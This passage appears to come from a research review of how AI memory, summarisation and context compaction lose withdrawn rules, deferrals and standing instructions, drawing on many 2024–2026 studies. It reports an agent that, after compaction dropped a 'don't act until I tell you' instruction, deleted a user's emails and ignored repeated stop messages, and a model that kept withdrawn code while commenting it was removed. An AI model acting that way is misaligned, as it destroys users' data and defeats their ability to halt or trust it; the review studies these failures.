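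The first question was whether a system would notice a withdrawal written in ordinary prose. Mem0, LangMem and a third system, cognee, stored both policies but did not mark the old one as revoked in any of the nine scenarios. Zep marked it as revoked in six, and Graphiti, the engine Zep is built on, did so in four.

In a separate test, the researchers made sure the old policy was already marked. Graphiti still returned it in every scenario, and so did mem0 with its usual filter switched off. Both ranked the revoked policy above the current one. Agents using these results took the forbidden action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. They saw the text of both policies but no dates or marks, so they had no reliable way to tell which was current.

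Shen and colleagues suggest that the old policies ranked higher because their wording tended to be more absolute. In the competition, a search based only on similar wording may also rank the old rule higher, because Tuesday's "Entries must be in by 18:00" matches the question "When must entries be in?" more closely than Wednesday's "Scrap the 18:00 thing, midnight stands."

Telling the agents to disregard outdated facts lowered the rate of forbidden actions only to 37.2%. Removing marked records before the agents saw them lowered it to zero. Mem0 does this by default, so the 43.1% doesn't describe its normal settings. But such a filter works only if the system has marked the right record, and the prose test shows how often that step fails.

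A missing mark doesn't always lead to a wrong decision, though. In the prose test, agents took the forbidden action in 44 of 810 trials with cognee, 81 with Graphiti and 364 with Zep. With mem0, the number was 5 or 24, depending on the settings, even though its filter had no marks to read. mem0 looks worse here than in Kwon's test, where it handled a revocation in the same conversation. This may be because Kwon looked at the content of the notes and the agent's decisions, whereas the figure of none in nine counts only marks on old records.

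### Traces of an abandoned interpretation

A correction can also fail after the old statement has disappeared from the text. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting and writes a polished, optimistic memo. The user then explains that it is an engineering postmortem, a meeting about why a launch failed. The assistant adds the causes of the failure, but the memo still reads as if it were for the board.

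The study calls such leftovers old-hypothesis contamination. It expresses the idea as

C = max(0, φ(y, z⁻) − φ(y, z⁺))

Here y is the final answer, z⁻ is the abandoned interpretation, z⁺ is the correct one, and φ is how strongly the answer supports an interpretation. C is above zero only when the answer fits the abandoned interpretation better than the correct one. The formula is a way of thinking about the problem. In the experiments, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged each answer by scoring how much of the abandoned interpretation remained. The average score is not a percentage and can exceed 1.

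Lin and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on a main set of 290 writing, planning and coding tasks. Each task had an ambiguous request followed by a clarification, and they also tested the same information with the clarification first. Pro succeeded on 50.0% of tasks when the clarification came first and 42.8% when the ambiguous request came first. For Flash, the rates were 55.4% and 45.7%.

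Pro met the task's explicit requirements about 74% of the time in either order, so a checker that only went through a list of requirements would have missed the drop in success. Coding left the most traces, with a score of 0.256 compared with 0.125 for writing, probably because an early assumption can shape the whole structure of a program. In coding tasks, the models acknowledged the correction 93.5% of the time but acted on it only 86.4%.

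The study also compared several ways of carrying a conversation forward. The single-state ledger in the table is an explicit record that holds one current version of the task.

| Method | Success rate | Contamination score |
|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 43.2% | 0.177 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 44.3% | 0.182 |
| Summary memory | 48.7% | 0.228 |
| Single-state ledger | 44.6% | 0.295 |

Summaries helped the models complete more tasks, but the models also retained more of the old interpretation, so a system can become more useful overall while getting worse at dropping what the user has corrected. The ledger, a list of current rules, scored surprisingly poorly. The study's explanation is that a ledger with room for only one state forces the model to settle questions that are still open. A table of competition rules therefore needs a place for undecided proposals such as "the organiser is considering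 a fifth member", or the system may record the proposal under team size as a decision.

The contamination score was even higher, at 1.029, when a prompt asked the models to list multiple hypotheses and none were struck out. A list of possible interpretations is useful only if something removes the ones the principal has ruled out.

A separate analysis found that 62.5% of summaries made an ambiguous request seem settled, while the rest preserved the ambiguity. This is close to hardening, except that the uncertainty came from the request itself and not from a hedge. Only 5% of the summaries contained the wrong interpretation, so most of this false certainty didn't visibly mislead the model. But those summaries no longer showed that a later message might change the answer.

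Lin and colleagues then tried a rollback, telling the model after the clarification to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer. Success rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and the contamination score fell from 0.100 to zero. This suggests that models often patch an existing answer when they should start again. Similarly, if a system edits yesterday's digest to add Wednesday's message, the 18:00 deadline may remain in a heading or a reminder. Writing a new digest from the organiser's posts leaves no old digest text to carry over.

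The rollback result is encouraging, but all the extra tests of this kind came to only 200 trials. The researchers treat these tests as checks on the explanation, not as proof that a prompt solves the problem. They also accept that some of the order effect may come from models giving more weight to recent text. The study used two models from one family, both well behind the best of late 2026, and one of them did the judging. Its tasks concern a model's wrong guess about what a user wants, which is not quite the same as a rule that the principal made and then withdrew.

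### Withdrawn instructions that models still follow

*Dead text or binding clause?* (Zhu, 2026) tested actual withdrawals in 67 programming tasks. In each task, a user asks for several extra helper functions and later withdraws one of these requests, leaving the others in force. A program then checks whether the finished code still contains the unwanted function, so the result doesn't depend on another model's grading.

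The small model Qwen3 8B still followed the withdrawn request in 1.1% of cases with two extra requests, 23.8% with five, and 40.3% with eight. Sometimes it wrote the function and added a comment that the function had been removed. A digest system's statement that it has applied a correction is therefore weak evidence that it has.

The problem appeared as soon as the user withdrew the request and didn't grow as the conversation continued. The number of other rules mattered more than how far back the withdrawal was. If this carries over to digests, they are riskier for a competition with many small rules than for one with a long, quiet thread.

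Two stronger models, Qwen3 Max and Kimi K2.7 Code, made no such error in about 600 attempts each, so current frontier models can probably handle a plain withdrawal in a short conversation. Shen and colleagues, by contrast, found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to follow a revoked policy. The two results are compatible because a stronger model can make better use of a withdrawal only if it sees it. The models in the coding test could see the withdrawal, but the memory system in the policy test hid it, giving the agents two conflicting rules and no sign of which had replaced the other.

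Adding one sentence that recorded the withdrawal cut the small model's error rate from 13.5% to 8.7%, while an irrelevant note of similar length made no detectable difference. A sentence that also gave a positive replacement cut the rate to 4.7%. Rewriting all the current requirements as a single list eliminated the error but raised the share of answers unreadable as code from 0.2% to 6%. The benefit of recording only the withdrawal is less certain, because it was borderline in one of Zhu's statistical checks. The scripts were all in Chinese and concerned only Python code.

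### A reversal that cancels the wrong statement

Now suppose the competition has two deadlines at 18:00, one on Thursday for sketches and one on Friday for final entries. The organiser writes "Scrap the 18:00 thing", meaning Friday's. A system that applies the withdrawal to Thursday's deadline makes two errors, because it keeps a stale rule and removes a valid one. The stale-rule rate counts only the first error, so a tester also has to check that the rules nobody withdrew are still there.

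Deng and colleagues describe a real case of this kind in the memory system Mem0. A user called Dave said he had gone to a car show "last weekend", and Mem0 stored this. When he later mentioned going to a different car show "last Friday", Mem0 treated the second visit as an update to the first and overwrote the date, so one of the two visits was lost from the record. In another case, a later update changed the date of an old memory about an artwork from August to October.

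Both cases involve statements that share a subject but describe different events. Rules often look alike in the same way. "Sketches are due at 18:00" and "Entries are due at 18:00" differ by one word, and a system that looks for the most similar note may choose the wrong one. Condensing tends to remove details that distinguish such rules, such as their dates, names and scope.

Even software meant to prevent the use of outdated rules can make this mistake. Shen and colleagues built a guard that looks for contradictory records and hides the older one. When the records had no dates, an early version used the order of the search results to decide which was older, but the results were sorted by relevance. On one system, the guard hid the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of forbidden actions from 0% to 100%. The later version keeps both records and reports the conflict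 when it can't establish which is older. A digest could also report that it's unclear which deadline the organiser withdrew, which is more useful than a confident wrong answer.

Even when the system picks the right note, overwriting can leave it without the earlier rule. If Tuesday's 18:00 deadline replaces midnight in the store, and the organiser then writes only "Scrap the 18:00 thing", the system has no deadline to return to. "Midnight stands" would restate the old rule, but people don't always add it. Lawyers face a similar question about which rule applies after a repeal.

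Deletion has received little testing. The 160 failures in *MemTrace* included no deletion errors, but this is weak evidence that deletion works, because Mem0 was the only one of the four systems that supported it and the benchmarks rarely required it. Delete operations made up only 1.02% of the changes in Mem0's logs.

### What people and systems derived from the old rule

A system may cancel the right statement but keep the conclusions drawn from it. Suppose that on Tuesday an assistant tells the organiser, "Then the judges can start at 19:00 on Friday." This plan makes no sense if entries close at midnight, but removing the 18:00 deadline on Wednesday doesn't remove the plan, and a search for "18:00" wouldn't find it.

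*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) examines the same problem when users ask an assistant to forget something. In one example, a user tells an assistant that they live in Paris. Deleting that message and the assistant's acknowledgement doesn't fully remove this information, because later replies still contain clues to the city. In the study, ChatGPT and Copilot also brought up facts that users had asked them to forget.

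In the experiments, a user shared facts, asked the system to forget some of them, and then asked questions about those facts. With short personal facts, GPT-4.1 nano with ordinary conversation memory answered 100% of these questions correctly before the request and 96% after it. GPT-5 nano went from 100% to 98.5%. On a second set of longer facts about fictional authors, GPT-5 nano's accuracy rose from 89% to 95%. Ohrimenko suggests this may be because the request to forget repeats the fact and puts it closer to the later question. Withdrawals have the same problem, since "Scrap the 18:00 thing" contains the time it is meant to remove.

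These were small models, but a newer test found a similar problem. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna the full conversation, and the model scored 84.4% for retaining information but only 26.8% for forgetting it on request.

Ohrimenko proposes recording which earlier messages the model used for each reply. Deleting a message then also removes every reply that used it, every reply that used those replies, and so on. With this method, accuracy on the short personal facts fell from 100% to 2.5% for both models, close to the 1% to 2% of a model with no memory. Accuracy on the facts that the user wanted to keep hardly changed.

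Deleting every message with similar wording worked less well. In a smaller test, a loose similarity threshold reduced accuracy on the forgotten facts to 9% but cut accuracy on the facts worth keeping from 100% to 86%. Matching the dependence method's low accuracy on the forgotten facts required an even looser threshold, which left only 25.8% of the facts worth keeping.

Summaries make dependencies harder to manage because one summary may draw on hundreds of messages. If every later prompt includes that summary, deleting one old message could mean deleting almost everything that followed. Ohrimenko proposes treating a summary as a derived message and rewriting it from the remaining sources. But the method tracks how replies depend on earlier messages, not how one user's message relates to another, so it could miss a competitor's own post that repeats the old deadline.

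Withdrawing a rule also differs from asking a system to forget an address, where the person wants no trace of it left. Competitors may need to know that the organiser set an 18:00 deadline and then dropped it, especially if they read Tuesday's message and missed Wednesday's. For rules, the dependence set is therefore more useful as a list of things to review than to erase.

### What memory benchmarks test

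Most memory benchmarks that cover change test facts, such as a user's new job or address, rather than rules. *Supersede* uses the knowledge-update questions in LongMemEval, where a fact from one session changes in a later one. It also describes Memora, a 2026 benchmark that penalizes answers based on replaced or deleted memories. LoCoMo, an older, widely used benchmark, has no separate category for updates.

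HaluMem (2025) has separate questions for conflicting memories and for updates. *Route to Remember* (2026) chose it as its main benchmark partly because it asks questions after every session, not just at the end. Checking after each session matters for rules because a digest that is correct by Friday may have been wrong on Wednesday, when people were acting on it.

*CMI-Mem* (2026) describes the selective forgetting section of MemoryAgentBench, where each conversation gives a fact and later corrects it, but the original wording stays in the conversation. To answer some questions correctly, the system must accept a planted fact that is false in the real world. *CMI-Mem* therefore warns that scores on those questions reflect more than how well a system manages its memory.

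*STALE* (2026) tests models on 400 scenarios, with 1,200 questions, in which a later message implies but doesn't state that an old memory is out of date. Models that recognized the outdated memory didn't always apply the new information. They also tended to accept the old fact when a question assumed it. For the competition, such a question might be "Will I make the 18:00 deadline if I upload at 17:50?" A bare "yes" would leave the outdated deadline uncorrected. Changes that should also have invalidated other memories were especially difficult, as the dependence problem would suggest.

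A few studies test what happens when rules or permissions are withdrawn. Shen and colleagues tested organisational policies, and Zhu tested a user's requirements for code. *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026) gives agents corrections, stop orders and revoked permissions, and compares their responses with a fixed policy. Some of its delegated permissions end when the permission they came from ends, while others survive. A competition might need the same distinction if the organiser dismissed a co-organiser who had already granted extensions.

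*ResidualAuth* (2026) tests whether an agent with limited memory keeps enough information to handle later revocations. In one example, the agent's memory holds two grants and the agent may edit a document. When someone revokes the first grant, that permission ends. The summary "the agent may edit the document" would have been correct before the revocation, but it omits the fact that the permission depended on the first grant. A summary can therefore describe the current rules accurately and still lack what a reader needs to understand the next withdrawal.

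These tests score answers, actions or the contents of a memory, not a digest written for people to follow, so they don't measure how often such digests state stale rules. Scores on personal facts are a poor substitute. When a user moves from Paris to Lyon, the new city replaces the old one, and a system can do well by always choosing the latest value. But a principal who withdraws a rule may give no replacement, bring back an earlier rule, or cancel the rule for one team only. In the last case, a system that applies the latest message to everyone will get the rule wrong for every other team.

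## Meetings and group discussions: proposals, objections and decisions

In the competition's channel, only the organiser set the rules, so a reader could settle most questions by finding their latest statement. In a meeting, the last person to speak on a subject may have no authority to decide it. People also agree out of politeness, talk past each other and move on without stating a result. A summarizer has to work out who can decide, whether that person did, and whether the decision still stood at the end of the meeting.

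### A proposal that seems to pass

Suppose the organiser meets with Mina, who is a judge, and Tom, who runs the website. Only the judges currently score the entries, and only the organiser can change that rule.

1. Mina opens with "I propose that a public vote counts for a fifth of the score."
2. "Sounds good," Tom replies. "I could put up a voting page tonight."
3. The organiser adds, "Yeah, nice."
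4. "Great, so we're agreed," Mina concludes.
5. Then Tom sees a problem: "I can't stop people voting twice. My mum would vote forty times."
6. "Let's leave it until next week, then," the organiser answers.

Correct minutes could read: "Mina proposed that a public vote should count for a fifth of the score. Tom can't yet stop people voting twice. The organiser put off the decision until next week, so the judges alone still score the entries."

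Faulty minutes might read: "The team agreed that a public vote will count for a fifth of the score. Tom will put up the voting page tonight." The first sentence turns a proposal into a decision and leaves out the deferral. It also attributes the decision to "the team", although only one of the three could decide. The second turns Tom's offer into a commitment. "The organiser rejected a public vote" would be just as wrong, because the proposal is still open.

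It's unclear whether "Yeah, nice" was a decision or just a friendly response. The sixth remark either reversed a decision or postponed one, and the minutes come out the same either way. But if the meeting had ended after Mina's "so we're agreed", the transcript alone wouldn't show whether a decision had been made, and the safest minutes would quote the organiser and mark the matter as unconfirmed.

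Whether a group has reached a decision also depends on who has the authority to make it. If the three were a committee that decided by majority, the first four remarks could have amounted to a valid decision. The conversation doesn't show which arrangement applies, so the summarizer has to learn it from another source.

### What counts as assent

*Point of Order* (2025) has separate labels for three steps that faulty minutes merge. "I propose we adopt option B" is a proposal, "I agree with Councillor X" is agreement, and a third label applies when the chair or a member states the result. Mina's "so we're agreed" would probably get the third label. The label describes only the remark's role in the conversation and doesn't mean the remark is binding, since Mina can't change the rules.

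When people in a meeting stay silent, the transcript has no words for an annotator to label. *An argumentative annotation schema for meeting discussions* points out that silence may express agreement after a question like "Do you have something to object?" People also agree by applauding, and disagree by gesture or facial expression. If the organiser asks for objections and nobody speaks, the transcript shows the question followed by the next topic, even if two people were shaking their heads.

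The meaning of a short reply can vary even when its words are preserved. *Summarizing Decisions in Spoken Meetings* (2016) used "yeah" and "yes" as clues that a remark belonged to a decision. A prompt in *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) instead has the model ignore replies such as "okay" and "I agree", on the grounds that they carry no meaningful information. This suits the prompt's purpose of checking who said what, but in minutes, "I agree" from the person in charge may be the whole decision.

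Summaries can also report jokes as facts. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) gives an example in which Alyssa mocks a singer's performance of the national anthem: "The best part is that she acts like she nailed it." The summary reported that Alyssa liked the performance. A similar mistake in the competition's minutes would record Tom's mother's joke about voting forty times as a real plan.

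The conventional wording of minutes may add to the problem. A prompt in *You need to MIMIC to get FAME* (2025) asks a model to frame points as "decisions or facts" and suggests the phrase "It was agreed...". The prompt is harmless there because it turns Wikipedia articles into imitation meeting summaries, so there is no real decision to distort. For a real meeting, the same instruction would encourage a model to report proposals as decisions.

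### Finding decisions in a transcript

Research on detecting decisions has relied heavily on the AMI corpus, 100 hours of recorded meetings. In most of its business meetings, participants play employees of an electronics company who design a television remote control over four sessions (*Rethinking Meeting Effectiveness*, 2026). The annotations include a summary of each meeting's decisions. *Learning About Meetings* (2013) describes links between these summaries and the remarks that support or reflect them, which let a reader trace a decision back to the conversation.

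The 2016 study trained classifiers to find decision-related remarks in this corpus. Besides "yeah" and "yes", the clues they used included question-and-answer pairs and how close a remark was to phrases like "wrap up" or "recap". But finding these remarks is not enough for a faithful summary. All six remarks in the invented meeting concern the public vote, and the clue words point towards the organiser's "Yeah, nice" rather than the deferral.

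For *Meeting Decision Tracker* (2022), three annotators marked each remark as a decision or not. Their agreement reached a kappa of only 0.672, even though they shared a list of typical expressions such as "I decided to..." and "I have to...". A yes-or-no label also doesn't fit "Let's leave it until next week" well, because that remark is a decision about the timetable but not the vote.

*Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) compared a language model's lists of issues from city council meetings with lists by research assistants. The model accurately classified whether the council had voted on an issue, but it tended to omit or merge routine items, including consent calendars, which are lists of matters that a council approves together. A rule change on such a list could take effect without appearing in the summary. For one meeting in Compton, California, the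 assistants listed 35 issues and the model listed 26, with 21 in common.

*GADR* (da Silva and Gama, 2026) found informal meetings harder when it used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract software design decisions from five real project meetings, four with student teams and one with senior researchers. Experts listed 23 decisions, and the system's 17 records covered about 18 of them. The system sometimes recorded tentative discussions as accepted decisions, and it recorded one technology as a rejected alternative when the discussion had been tentative. The study gives no rate for either error.

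Before writing the records, the system reviewed its own list of decisions for overlap, fragmentation, omissions, noise and duplicates. None of these categories covered whether the team had actually decided. The template makes this more serious because each record has a "Decision" heading, and anything under it looks settled. Da Silva and Gama recommend that future versions show each decision's status so that people can correct it.

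The system searched the web and a library of decision records from other projects to enrich its records, and some of the invented detail came from these searches. The system wrote in one record that a student game should support "5000+ Daily Active Users", a figure that no one had mentioned in the meeting and that came from an unrelated project's record. For the competition, the equivalent would be minutes that include another contest's voting rules.

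A system can also extract the right decision but assign it to the wrong person. In a synthetic meeting in *OSynth* (2026), speech recognition got names wrong, and the action items drawn from the transcript then had the wrong assignees.

### How researchers classify the errors

The error categories used for dialogue summaries rarely match the questions that matter for rules. In *What's Wrong?*, Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024) annotated 200 meeting summaries for nine types of error. They found that 81% of the summaries omitted important topics entirely, 62% contained a hallucination, and 19% had a reference error, which includes crediting a remark to the wrong speaker. The researchers built the collection to contain many errors and used several older models, so these rates don't show how often such errors normally occur.

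None of the study's nine error types is specific to standing. "The team agreed" would probably count as a hallucination, which the study defines to include misrepresenting the transcript. Leaving out the deferral would be an omission. The study therefore provides no hardening rate, and readers can't calculate one from its totals.

*TofuEval* comes closer, with a category for stating an opinion as fact as well as one for tense and modality. In one example, a summary says a judge "has allowed" students to graduate, when the ruling merely could allow them to. GPT-3.5 Turbo made at least one factual error in 10.9% of its summaries of the main topics of city council meetings, compared with 22.2% for broadcast interviews. When the prompt asked about a side topic in a council meeting, the rate rose to 19.8%. These percentages cover every type of factual error.

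Ferracane and colleagues found inconsistencies in about 23% of GPT-4's summaries of everyday conversations. Across GPT-4 and a smaller model, about 38% of the errors were what the study calls circumstantial inference, where the dialogue suggests something without establishing it. For example, when Cameron called Peyton "Honey", the summary described Peyton as Cameron's daughter. Such inferences made up only 1% of errors in an older summarizer, BART. A meeting summary makes the same kind of guess if it reports that "the team agreed" on the basis of three friendly replies. GPT-4 and the smaller model also often credited statements to the wrong person, which accounted for 58% of their reference errors, compared with 5% of BART's.

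These 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest. *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) reports human annotations of summaries that Llama 3.3 70B wrote of 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant. In 20.8% of them, the summary presented something a speaker said as a fact, which the study calls viewpoint distortion. In 29.7%, it skipped at least one turn of the conversation, usually from the middle. Similar omissions in a meeting summary could leave out deferrals, since most deferrals in a meeting with a long agenda come somewhere in the middle.

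Ramnath and colleagues also have a category for changed meaning, but it covers exaggerations and misread idioms as well as questions that become statements, so it can't serve as a hardening rate either. Each conversation has only two parties, one of them a machine, so the study doesn't test whether summaries preserve the difference between a chair's ruling and a colleague's enthusiasm for a proposal.

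### Where annotators disagree

Kirstein and colleagues' annotators agreed slightly less about partial omissions and irrelevant material than about other errors, because judging either depends on what the reader needs. Ramnath and colleagues consider viewpoint distortion acceptable when little is at stake but a problem in higher-stakes conversations, such as one between a bank and its client.

Annotators can also accept summaries that a strict rule would reject. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) includes a checklist, based partly on 46 labelled examples, for judging conversation summaries. One item covers whether suggestions, tentative plans and open questions keep their certainty and status, and another covers jokes and hypotheticals. But the checklist also allows plausible interpretive conclusions, because annotators had accepted summaries that contained them. If a speaker's views are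 mixed or shifting, it is enough for the summary to reflect one view the speaker expressed.

That seems fair for a conversation about films but would be dangerous for rules. A summary that said "The organiser liked the idea of a public vote" might pass even if it left out the deferral, because the organiser did express that view.

People who attended a meeting aren't necessarily better at checking the decisions extracted from it. In da Silva and Gama's study, students agreed with the extracted decision in 52 of 55 ratings, although experts found tentative ideas recorded as decisions. One student did object that the team had discussed a Python script only as a possibility. For two of the five meetings, the expert's list also omitted decisions that the system had found and the transcript supported.

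### Results on newer models

Newer models leave out much less. *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (2026) gives separate scores for faithfulness and completeness on meetings.

| Model | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.2 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5 nano | 95.7 | 54.7 |
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 96.6 | 20.9 |

All four models score above 95 for faithfulness, but their completeness scores differ widely. A summary such as "Mina proposed a public vote, and Tom and the organiser responded warmly" could score well for faithfulness while leaving out the deferral. The scores don't separate hardening or missed reversals from other errors.

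Many people now ask an AI assistant about a meeting instead of reading the minutes. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models answer such questions, using 20 transcripts. One AI system wrote natural questions, learning as it went which kinds the models answered badly, and another graded the answers. GPT-5.2-chat gave an unfaithful or incomplete answer to 5.2% of the questions, GPT-4.1 to 10.1% and GPT-4.1 mini to 15.3%.

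Those rates depend on the search for difficult questions. On five transcripts, the full search found failures in 7.1% of answers, while choosing the kinds of question at random found them in 2.9%. The grader used a model from the same family as the strongest assistant, and it also makes mistakes. On a separate test set, about 15% of the answers it flagged as failures were acceptable.

Overconfident paraphrase was the most common failure, making up 27.3% of failures, followed by unjustified quantification (16.9%) and attributing remarks to the wrong speaker (16.0%). Some overconfident paraphrases may be cases of hardening, but the 27.3% figure doesn't measure how often hardening occurred. GPT-5.2-chat's distinctive weakness was inventing action items, such as the one assigning Tom to build a voting page that night.

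With GPT-5.2-chat, failures were least common in parliamentary sessions (3.4%) and most common in product design meetings (7.0%). This fits with the results on council votes, and formal procedure may make it easier to see what a meeting has decided. But errors in answers about parliamentary sessions were more often severe.

### Trials of AI note-taking in medicine

Some of the most detailed audits of automatic note-taking come from medicine, where products called AI scribes listen to consultations and draft the doctor's notes. A consultation is much like a small meeting, because the doctor considers options aloud, the patient responds, and only some of the options become orders.

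In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. They included scripted scenarios and recordings of real clinicians with actor patients. Claude Opus 5 identified possible errors in the 565 resulting notes and set aside those it rated unimportant. Two AI reviewers, one of them also Claude Opus 5, then tried to refute the rest, and a third model settled their disagreements. At least one error survived this review in 177 notes (31.3%). Two clinicians checked separate samples of the surviving errors, and one upheld 20 of 21 while the other upheld 12 of 12.

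The study classes two groups of errors as modality hardening. In the first group (32 findings from 11 consultations), the notes recorded planned tests as already done. One patient still had to arrange a heart tracing with reception, but the note listed it as done that day. In the second group (14 findings from 4 consultations), the notes recorded options as orders. For example, a choice between two antibiotics was recorded as two prescriptions.

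Those 46 findings are 7.4% of the 618 that survived. A hardening rate can't be calculated from these figures because nobody counted how many plans and options the scribes recorded correctly, and some errors appear in two findings.

In one consultation, the clinician mentioned a thumb splint, then immediately took it back and chose a wrist brace instead. Two of the three products recorded the splint as applied. The published classifications of scribe errors had no category for this, so earlier auditors who used them could have seen such errors without counting them separately. A single case can't show how common the problem is, but it shows that a product can miss a reversal even when it immediately follows the original remark.

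These figures depend heavily on how strict the reviewers are. When Fox and colleagues rechecked about a fifth of the notes, reviewers upheld 9.3% of the possible errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of those notes contained an error.

In a pilot by Taylor and colleagues, which Fox and colleagues describe, doctors assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18%. Reddy and colleagues had blinded raters score notes from eleven products and eighteen human note-takers on five standard cases, and the human notes scored higher on every measure. A randomized trial of two products covered more than 48,000 visits with a scribe, but it collected error reports by survey instead of checking the notes. None of these results shows how often a doctor had to change a firm statement back into a tentative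 one.

### Debates in the European Parliament

A summary of a debate should also show how contested a proposal was. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, measure this by comparing the arguments in a debate with those in its summary. A language model first decides which statements support or attack each provision, and which support or attack one another. Each provision then gets a strength between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means that the two sides balance:

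strength = 0.5 + 0.5 × (support − attack)

In the experiments, each argument starts with a strength of 0.2, and two arguments on the same side with strengths *a* and *b* combine to *a* + *b* − *ab*. Suppose one argument supports a provision, two attack it, and no other arguments support or attack those three. Support is 0.2 and attack is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.04 = 0.36, so the provision's strength is 0.42, which means slight net opposition. If the summary leaves out both attacks, the strength rises to 0.60. The provision then appears to have net support, even if every sentence in the summary is accurate.

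Cunningham and colleagues applied this to summaries of two debates from 2006 to 2008, written by Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. In the first debate, only 26% of provisions in Sonnet's summary and 19% in Haiku's stayed on the same side of the balance, compared with 53% and 47% in the second. BERTScore, a standard measure of similarity in meaning, barely distinguished the four summaries, with all scores between 0.82 and 0.84.

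One provision called for the EU's Better Regulation programme to continue. Its strength, which reflects the balance of arguments for and against it, was 0.47 in the debate, 0.54 in Sonnet's summary and 0.89 in Haiku's. Sonnet's summary kept five supporting arguments and six attacks, while Haiku's kept three supporting arguments and one attack. Haiku's summary makes a disputed proposal look almost unanimous, which resembles hardening, but the study doesn't count tentative remarks.

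The test of balance is strict when opinion is evenly divided. Sonnet's change from 0.47 to 0.54 counts as a failure, and a provision that starts at exactly 0.5 fails if it moves at all. The study lists strengths for seven provisions in the second debate, and four of them started at 0.50 after rounding. A second, looser test allows a change of up to 0.1. Sonnet's summaries passed it for 52% of provisions in the first debate and 40% in the second, while Haiku's passed it for 30% in the first and none in the second.

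Even people find it difficult to judge whether one statement supports another. Three coders with expertise in EU politics labelled pairs of arguments, and their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.30 to 0.54 depending on the topic. Claude Haiku, which labelled the arguments for the main test, matched the final human labels 68% of the time. It counted a sentence about investing in education, research and innovation as support for the Better Regulation provision, although many readers would call the two unrelated. Some of the apparent distortion may therefore come from the labelling rather than the summaries.

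Members of the Parliament vote after the debate, and a provision with a strength of 0.47 can also pass, so strength does not determine the outcome. Even a summary that preserved every argument would leave the reader unsure what the Parliament decided unless it included the result of the vote.

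## Standing instructions that disappear when an agent condenses its history

Suppose the organiser gives an AI agent this job: "Go through my posts and suggest changes to the rules page, but don't publish anything until I tell you to." The agent reads posts for an hour until its history gets too long, then condenses that history into a summary. This time the agent itself reads the summary. If the summary leaves out the instruction not to publish, the agent has a list of changes, a tool for publishing them and no reason to wait.

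*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "side constraint" for an instruction like "don't act until I tell you to". The paper defines a side constraint as a user's requirement or preference that governs how a system carries out a task and continues to apply later in the session. It holds until the user revises or revokes it, or until its scope ends. Removing it changes which ways of reaching the task's goal are acceptable, but not the goal itself.

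### How compaction works

Anthropic describes compaction in four steps, and other companies' agents work in much the same way. First, the software that runs the agent counts the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the history, and compaction starts when the count passes a threshold. This threshold is usually below the model's context window, which is the most text the model can take in at once. On Amazon's cloud service, Claude's default threshold is 150,000 tokens, according to AWS's *Compaction*.

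Next, a model receives the history and a prompt for summarizing it. Anthropic's default prompt, which Wang and colleagues reproduce, covers "anything that would be helpful", including the current state and next steps, but doesn't mention the user's constraints. The prompt in OpenClaw, an open-source agent, has a separate heading for "any constraints, preferences, or requirements mentioned by user". On Amazon's service, a developer's own prompt replaces the default, so a developer who asks only for code details loses everything else the default would have covered.

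The summary then replaces the history, and the agent continues from it. The software usually puts the system prompt (the developer's fixed instructions) back in front of the summary, but an instruction the user typed into the conversation survives only if the summary repeats it. OpenAI returns the summary in encrypted form, which makes it hard for a user to check whether it still contains a given rule.

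Many agents keep the full transcript on disk but don't work from it. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Context Compaction Theory* that writing a new 100,000-token summary of an 800,000-token history with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes. An agent working from the full transcript would have to do this for every new request, so agents instead summarize once and build each later summary on the one before.

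The model also has to write the summary before the next request arrives. If the agent has spent the past hour reading posts, an instruction that restricts publishing has not yet applied to anything.

### The deleted emails

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta. Yue had asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". According to Yue's account, reproduced in Willison (2026), this had worked well on a small "toy" inbox, but the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction.

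Willison also describes screenshots of the exchange, in which Yue asked the agent at 18:00 what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands. One was labelled as trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of emails to keep. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

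Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue later called it a "rookie mistake". A researcher quoted in that article said the agent had deleted the entire inbox, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted a large part of it.

The agent was already archiving old emails from other accounts when Yue gave it the new instruction, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*. It could therefore act on one job but had to wait on the other, and a summary could easily have merged the two. This is a guess, since the screenshots show the agent's commands but not its summary. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after three new messages telling it to stop.

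### The inbox experiment

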